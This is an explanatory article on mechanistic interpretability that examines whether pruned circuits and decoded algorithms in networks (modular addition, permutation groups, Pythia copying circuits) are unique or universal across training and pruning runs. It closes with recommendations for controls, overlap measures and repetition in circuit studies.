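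Most of their networks fitted neither description. Of the transformers that answered every validation example correctly, only 34 per cent of those with one layer met the test for circular number representations, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others had representations shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not decode in detail. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including theirs.

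The 34 per cent may be too low, because the test is strict. It takes the four directions in which the number representations vary most and requires each to follow a single wave almost perfectly. If two circles are equally strong, these directions can mix them arbitrarily. A direction that mixes two frequencies equally scores 0.5, while a network needs an average of 0.995 to pass. Some networks that failed may have used circles, though that can't explain a representation shaped like a straight line.

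### One algorithm or several?

Two more recent papers argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the hidden neurons just before the ReLU step. The inputs for each frequency would form a circle if the network had already added the angles at that point, as Zhong and colleagues' clock does, and would fill a disc if it had only added the two positions.

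They found discs in both kinds of transformer, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also compared the neurons' preferred inputs in 703 trained networks (703 of each of four architectures, according to the appendix) and found the two kinds of transformer almost indistinguishable.

This contradicts Zhong and colleagues' account of where the clock algorithm multiplies, but it fits the original account by Nanda and colleagues, who attributed the angle addition to the attention and the hidden neurons together. It doesn't necessarily contradict Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the outputs, because two networks can start with the same disc and process it differently afterwards.

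A third design, which feeds *a* and *b* into the network separately, looked different. Its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which records both positions instead of only their sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same family, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. But the flattening loses information, so whether the two should count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Every pair of opposite numbers ends up at the centre of the disc, while the torus keeps the pairs apart.

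McCracken and colleagues claim more broadly that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The approximate version replaces each remainder with a group of candidate answers that one frequency doesn't clearly separate. In the table for 3 + 5 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 to 1, 4 and 5, and frequency 3 to 1, 3 and 6, so 1 is the only answer in all three groups.

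McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, with many settings and with both prime and composite moduli. In ordinary feed-forward networks, replacing every hidden neuron with an ideal sum of waves kept accuracy at 100 per cent. In transformers, this worked only in the first layer, and later layers needed additional terms. With modulus 66, networks used frequencies that divide 66 evenly more often than others. The groups for these frequencies match exact remainders, so the result supports the link with the theorem.

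The claim excludes a table of memorised answers, for instance, and would be hard to reconcile with a network that relied on a straight-line representation. But McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm as a template, and clocks and pizzas can be very different implementations of it, so their claim is compatible with a real difference between the two. The two papers also share several authors and the same model of a neuron, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

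### Networks that combine permutations

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether the circle method extends beyond addition by training networks on groups. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. One example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of reordering five objects.

The proposed algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. To combine *a* and *b*, the network looks up their matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer *c* by multiplying the result by the matrix for the reverse of *c* and adding up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when *c* is correct. In modular addition, each frequency is a representation whose matrices are rotations, and the total is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$,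 twice the score in the circle method.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar mechanisms for the same task. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, while under weak universality they follow the same general principles but differ in the details.

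Their results support the weak version. They examined seven groups and two architectures with four seeds each, and found the same algorithm throughout, but the representations varied. In a further 50 training runs on $S_5$, most networks used two of the six useful representations, some used more, and one representation never appeared. The most common were "sign", which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and "standard", which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

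The networks also didn't consistently learn the most efficient representation. "Standard" was more common than a closely related one that performs better for the same total size of weights. This is evidence against the assumption that training leads every network to one best solution.

Researchers also disagree about what the shared algorithm is. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later decoded networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is a set of related operations, such as all the reorderings that move the first object to second place. Each neuron responds to certain cosets, and the network finds the answer that fits them all. If two teams can find such different algorithms in networks trained the same way, then a finding that every network shares one algorithm partly reflects the description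 the researchers started with.

### Connections, frequencies and algorithm families

Udell and colleagues pruned their image networks, but the studies of modular addition and permutations decoded networks without pruning them. Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues removed frequencies or representations to test their explanations, but didn't search for a smallest set of parts. When He and colleagues write that weight decay "prunes" noise, they mean that a penalty shrinks unneeded weights during training. The studies that didn't prune therefore show what separately trained networks have in common, but not whether a pruning mask would reveal it.

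A mask describes a network at the level of connections or units, where agreement is hardest to find. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that pruning can create differences between networks that compute exactly the same function. Asiaee made copies of a ReLU network by rescaling its hidden units by factors between 0.01 and 100, then pruned the units whose activity varied least. The units kept in different copies had a Jaccard similarity of 0.35, compared with about 0.33 by chance. A score that also accounted for outgoing weights kept the same units every time. Separately trained networks can differ in scale as well as in the order of their units, so a low overlap between their masks may reflect the pruning rule more than the networks themselves.

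A mask over neurons could be more informative about which frequencies a network uses, because most neurons in these networks respond to a single frequency. A researcher could label each surviving neuron with its frequency and compare the lists across networks. The lists should still differ for networks like the four transformers trained modulo 113, because those networks had almost no frequencies in common before pruning.

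Two pruning runs on one network might also keep different frequencies. In the example modulo 7, any two of the three frequencies give the same lead, so a pruner that needs a lead of 1.5 could remove any one of them. He and colleagues' network has 11 frequencies, and if any four were enough, there would be 330 ways to choose them. The choice of which neurons to remove within a frequency is more constrained, because each neuron gives a noisy signal and the noise cancels only when the neurons' waves are spread evenly around the circle. Removing a few neurons could upset that balance.

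The networks that researchers have decoded use closely related algorithms. They represent the inputs as waves and combine several frequencies to single out the answer. A pruning mask alone would not show this. Nanda and colleagues found it by breaking the weights down into waves, and their explanation would hold whichever neurons or frequencies a network used.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Knowing that a network adds waves of several frequencies is enough to predict that it will generalise to new pairs of numbers. To predict which sums it will get wrong after losing a frequency, we need to know which frequencies remain and whether the network behaves like the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because only the Pizza algorithm is weakest on numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle.

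## What becomes of the claim that pruning reveals "the" mechanism?

Someone who calls a pruned network "the" mechanism could mean any of three things, and repeated runs bear on each of them differently.

| Claim | What it means | Which repeated runs can count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | This subnetwork can do the task. | None |
| Implementation | The trained network does the task this way. | Pruning runs on the same network |
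| Universality | Any network trained on the task does it this way. | Training runs |

Running a pruned subnetwork tests whether it is sufficient for the task. If another pruning run produces a different subnetwork, the first can still do the task. But a sufficiency claim has to specify which inputs it covers and what replaces the removed parts. When Makou and colleagues set the removed edges of their Pythia circuits to zero, instead of giving them signals from a corrupted input, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance.

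If two pruning runs on the same network find different circuits, the circuits can't both be the whole of how that network does the task, which casts doubt on the claim that pruning reveals how a given network works. That claim is compatible with finding different circuits in networks from separate training runs, since each network may use the circuit that pruning found in it.

A single network with a different mechanism refutes universality, but a different mask alone does not show a different mechanism, because different units can implement the same algorithm. Masks also vary between pruning runs. If the masks from two runs on one network share 60 per cent of their edges, a 60 per cent overlap between masks from two networks is not evidence that the networks differ.

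Exhaustive search removes that noise. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. For every set of hidden units, the researchers copied the set's activity from one input's run into another's and checked whether the output changed to match the first input's. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Because these sizes differ, the networks don't all share one circuit, even if their units are reordered. They may still share an algorithm, because three units in one network could store what two store in another. The sizes also depend on the cutoff, since a pair of units that succeeds 89 per cent of the time doesn't count.

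### The identifiability argument

The case against the implementation claim goes like this:

1. Researchers accept a circuit as the network's mechanism because it meets certain criteria, usually that it is small and does the task about as well as the full network.
2. Several circuits in the same network can meet these criteria.
3. Some of these circuits are incompatible, so they can't all be the network's mechanism.
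4. The criteria give no good reason to prefer one of the incompatible circuits to the others.
5. So meeting the criteria doesn't show that a circuit is the network's mechanism.

Premise 2 has good support. Researchers have counted dozens of error-free circuits in tiny XOR networks, and found two circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task but share hardly any edges. Chen and colleagues also prove that several circuits with little overlap and nearly the same outputs exist for the same task. The argument is that possible circuits far outnumber distinguishable outputs. Suppose 30 edges each add a number between −1 and 1 to an answer's score. There are about 1.07 billion ways to choose some of the edges, but every total lies between −30 and 30. If we divide that range into 60,000 steps of 0.001, each step contains about 18,000 selections on average. Many selections therefore produce almost the same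 score, and the same answer if that answer leads by a clear margin. This reasoning covers only outputs, so it doesn't show that the full network uses any of these circuits.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what "incompatible" means. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The placement condition seems too strict. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, "the network computes the answer in unit 1" and "the network computes the answer in unit 2" are both true, and they conflict only if one of them claims that its unit is the only one that computes the answer. Premise 3 is much safer for circuits that behave differently on new inputs, like the two pronoun rules that pruning found in a single weight-sparse model.

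A preference for small circuits is not enough to refute premise 4, because several circuits can tie for smallest and a network may not use its smallest sufficient part. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### A common core

Perhaps the circuits differ only in inessential parts, and the part they share is the real mechanism. Suppose a network has a shared part S of four edges and two interchangeable routes, P and Q, of three edges each. The network does the task whenever S and at least one complete route are present.

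| Selection | Edges | Does the task? | Minimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 4 | No | No |
| S + P | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| S + Q | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| S + P + Q | 10 | Yes | No |

The two minimal circuits share four of the ten edges in their union, a Jaccard similarity of 0.4. The shared edges, S, fail on their own, and the union works but isn't minimal. The right description is "S with either P or Q", which no single mask can represent.

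We can state it using blocking sets, because every working circuit must keep at least one edge from each. Each edge of S alone is a blocking set, and so is each of the nine pairs with one edge from P and one from Q. Removing single edges from the full network would identify S but miss both routes, because the network still works after losing any one edge in P or Q.

The copying circuits in Pythia look somewhat like this. In the largest model, the core of edges common to all five word-frequency conditions does the task poorly by itself, but it is clearly not arbitrary. The model has 25 attention heads that show the typical copying pattern, attending from the final word to the word the model has to copy, and Makou and colleagues found all 25 in this core.

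The shared core also shrinks as the runs become more varied. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits for the greater-than task on GPT-2 small, found by varying several search settings at once. The circuits all lay within a small part of the model, using only 464 of its 32,491 edges. But only 94 edges appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits, and only seven in more than 80 per cent.

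A majority vote keeps every edge that most runs select, rather than only the edges that all runs select. It worked well for the copying circuits in Pythia. In the S, P and Q example, though, a vote over five runs would return S plus whichever route more of them selected, and a vote over another five might return S plus the other route. With three equally common routes and many runs, each route would appear in about a third of the runs, so the vote would return S alone.

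### Noise or real alternatives?

Some of the variation between runs is noise that a better procedure could remove. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits per image class from a vision model, using between 8 and 128 images each time, and found that the circuits became more similar as the number of images increased. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 examples, drawn from about 10,000. A new method, CEAP, produced more similar circuits than the established EAP-IG, and the circuits from both methods matched the full model about equally well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability guarantees for a related problem, which is that exchanging the examples of a concept for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

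Several tasks can also look like one. *Demystifying Variance* reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so the researchers searched for a circuit separately for each template. Pooling the templates could make the resulting circuit depend on how many examples of each happened to be in the sample.

Better procedures can't remove alternatives that really exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by treating explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to respond, because they tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

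On this view, a pruned circuit is an estimate based on a limited number of inputs and interventions. Estimates can vary because the data are limited, and more data reduce that error. They can also vary because several answers fit the data equally well, however much data we collect. For example, if we only ever weigh two boxes together, a better scale will give us a more precise total but not the weight of either box.

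Whether one explanation fits best depends on the question as well as the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an interpretability question by which tests the explanation has to pass, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. For typical circuit discovery, the test is to run the task with everything outside the circuit switched off, the allowed explanations are subgraphs, and the error is the difference in outputs. The mechanism is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

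A pruner can return the same mask on every run even when other masks would work. If it always keeps route P over route Q, for example, it will never reveal Q, even though the unpruned network contains both. Finding Q requires a deliberate search for alternatives, like the one by Chen and colleagues.

### Stricter tests

A circuit has passed a weak test if it matches the full network only on the pruning data, with the rest of the network switched off. Several stricter tests could rule out false candidates.

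The simplest check is to test the circuits on inputs outside the pruning data. In the weight-sparse model pruned 100 times, prompts with two names of the same gender showed that some circuits had learned the wrong rule. This check works only if someone thinks of the right inputs.

Another option is to vary which outside parts are missing. When everything outside a circuit is removed, pruning can create behaviour by keeping one of two effects that normally cancel out. Suppose a circuit gives its answers only because three particular outside nodes are missing. If each trial removes each outside node with probability one half, all three will be missing in only one trial in eight, so the circuit will usually fail. An adversarial version searches for the worst combination of nodes to remove. This search needs limits, because choosing a new combination for every input might break even a faithful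 circuit by exploiting random noise. Requiring one combination for a whole batch of inputs helps to prevent this.

The values that replace removed parts matter too. Hadad and colleagues pruned small image networks by setting removed parts to zero or to their average, then checked whether each circuit still matched the full network for every replacement value in a continuous range. They also searched for circuits guaranteed to pass this check.

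| Images | Pass rate, zeros (%) | Pass rate, averages (%) | Average size, zeros | Average size, guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.4 | 33.3 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 58.0 | 55.7 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Traffic signs | 38.0 | 40.5 | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 57.1 | 63.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The guaranteed circuits are about the same size as the others, so meeting the stricter standard here doesn't make them much more complex. But finding one took between 3 and 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the ordinary methods, and current verification software can't handle large language models.

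Freezing layer normalisation at the full model's values gave mixed results in the weight-sparse models. Removing only some of the outside nodes at a time may make freezing unnecessary.

These tests all rule out false candidates, but S + P and S + Q would pass every one, because each does the task on all inputs no matter which edges of the other route are present. Distinguishing either one from the full mechanism requires intervening on the routes themselves, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows.

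In that example, a network reads one bit, X. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. With removed nodes set to zero, the network gives the right output with A alone, B alone, or both. Requiring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Since swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, no criterion that treats them equally can break the tie.

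If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B has no node A to change, so it predicts 0. The circuit containing only A makes the same mistake if we set B to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result correctly, so the richer test has a unique answer.

But that answer isn't minimal. If P and Q are routes of this kind, the same test would select all ten edges, S + P + Q. Pruning to the minimum removes one of the two routes. So a stricter test can support the claim that the network has one mechanism, but it also shows that the pruned circuit is only part of that mechanism.

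If some allowed explanation gets every test exactly right, adding tests can only reduce the number of such explanations, with no guarantee of reducing it to one. In the example we know which nodes to change, but in a large network, where a second route may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the remaining explanations.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

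One can also accept the identifiability argument but deny that it matters. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about a method for locating variables inside a network. Critics argued that its interventions can misrepresent the mechanism by activating normally dormant pathways. The method's defenders replied in part that people can still use its explanations to predict and control the model. If prediction and control are the goal, several explanations may serve equally well.

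The method in *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds a circuit for an unwanted behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and turns it into steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity to reduce the behaviour. The researchers repeated the process with two samples of examples.

| Behaviour | Jaccard similarity of edges | Cosine similarity of steering vectors | Reduction in the behaviour |
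| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic text | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.175 ± 0.011 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

The circuits for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differed more than those for toxic text, but their steering vectors were more alike. Each vector averages over many features, so it depends little on which edges the search found. Two samples are very few, but the differences between these circuits hardly matter to someone who only wants to steer the model.

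The differences between pruned circuits matter a lot for purposes other than prediction. Suppose a behaviour depends on S and either P or Q, and an engineer wants to stop it. An engineer who has found S + P and cuts an edge in P will see no change, because Q still works. Cutting an edge in S would have stopped the behaviour. S + P and S + Q both predict the network's normal outputs perfectly, so checking their predictions would not reveal this problem.

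Rival circuits usually make different predictions about new inputs or about damage to the network, and researchers can test those predictions. The circuits are rarely equivalent in the way that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are. Physicists can describe the motion of a planet with either theory, since the two start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

Testing whether an explanation is useful still requires controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a spurious explanation can also look impressive on a benchmark of practical usefulness unless researchers compare it with a suitable alternative.

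### What a study should report

A study that makes claims about mechanisms should repeat both training and pruning, for example by training five networks and pruning each one 20 times. The overlap between masks from the same network shows how noisy pruning is and provides a baseline for the overlap between networks. If masks from the same network have a typical similarity of 0.6, then a similarity of 0.55 between masks from different networks, after alignment, would suggest that the networks differ very little. A similarity of 0.1 would suggest either a real difference or a failed alignment.

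Analysis choices are worth varying as well as seeds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) combines variations in seven such choices and considers what happens when a company files a circuit with a regulator as its explanation. The resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable, whereas the copying circuits in Pythia worked almost as well on each other's data. One possible reason is that Makou and colleagues kept their main method fixed and varied mostly the words, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the method. A filed circuit may therefore reflect an analyst's defensible choices as much as the model.

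Measuring the overlap between circuits requires a chance baseline and more than one score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit. For each task, it reports the Jaccard similarity, the share of the smaller circuit that also lies in the larger one (containment), and the Jaccard similarity divided by the value expected for random circuits of the same sizes.

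| Task | Containment | Jaccard similarity | Multiple of chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 |
| Completing code documentation | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 |

On indirect object identification, the seeds' circuits have a Jaccard similarity of 0.53 but a containment of 0.93. The low Jaccard similarity therefore more likely reflects a difference in size than different routes, with one circuit about 1.7 times as large as the other and including most of it. By contrast, S + P and S + Q have a containment of 0.57, so each has edges that the other lacks. The multiple of chance can also mislead without the other scores. The copying and documentation tasks have similar overlaps, but one is 243 times chance and the other 45 times, because the random baselines differ.

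For masks from different networks, the study should report overlap before and after alignment. The chance baseline has to go through the same alignment, because if researchers choose the order of units that makes two masks agree most, even random masks will agree more than the usual formula predicts. Choosing the order from the dense networks' activity avoids this, since the order then doesn't depend on the masks.

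Tests on new inputs should compare the answers to each example as well as the average accuracy. It also helps to state the smallest difference that the test could have detected, so that a finding of no difference has a definite meaning. In the copying study, the smallest advantage on a circuit's own word band that the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

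Controls show whether the procedure would find a mechanism where none exists. The equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. Researchers can prune $B$ such networks in the same way as the trained one, count the number $m$ whose circuits score at least as well as the real circuit, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1+m}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If one of the 20 matches the real circuit, $p$ rises to 0.095.

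Such controls can change a conclusion. In an experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, small classifiers read the activity of the language model BERT and predicted whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

Another control keeps the trained weights but uses a nonsense task, to test whether pruning can extract behaviour that the network doesn't have. In a weight-sparse model, pruning did this with a circuit of about 30 nodes. Passing either control makes it more likely that a circuit reflects something the network learned, but it doesn't make the circuit unique, because S + P and S + Q would both pass.

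If several circuits survive all this, the study should report the whole set. A list of how often each edge appears helps, but it doesn't show which edges appear together. In the S, P and Q example, each edge of both routes might appear in half the runs, and only comparing the edges run by run would show that they form two groups of three.

### How much repetition is enough?

Suppose $n$ independent runs all give the same type of circuit. If another type has a probability $p$ of appearing in each run, the chance of missing it every time is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

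$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all of one type | Upper bound on the chance of another type (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45 |
| 12 | 22 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 59 | 5 |
| 299 | 1 |

Even if five runs match, another type could still appear in almost half of all runs. A type that appears in one run out of ten would be missing from all five runs 59 per cent of the time.

The researchers have to define the types of circuit before looking at the results. Otherwise they can describe the circuits loosely enough to count them all as one type. The runs also have to be independent, and they may not be if they all use pruning settings tuned on a single run.

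For the implementation claim, the bound applies to the pruning procedure, not the network. A pruner that always selects P over any alternative will return S + P in all 299 runs. The bound then correctly implies that another run is unlikely to return anything else, but it doesn't show whether Q exists.

Only separate training runs count as evidence for universality. Pruning five networks 20 times each produces 100 masks but only five independent networks, so the bound is 45 per cent rather than 3 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm in all four networks they trained for each combination of group and architecture. For any one combination, four matching networks are still consistent with another algorithm appearing in up to 53 per cent of training runs.

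Repetition on this scale takes a lot of computing. The copying study, with 75 main circuits in models of at most 1.4 billion weights, took about 736 hours of GPU time. Researchers with limited computing time should therefore decide which claim to test. It makes sense to prune one network many times with different methods to learn how it works, but to prune many networks, each just often enough to measure the noise, to learn what training usually produces.
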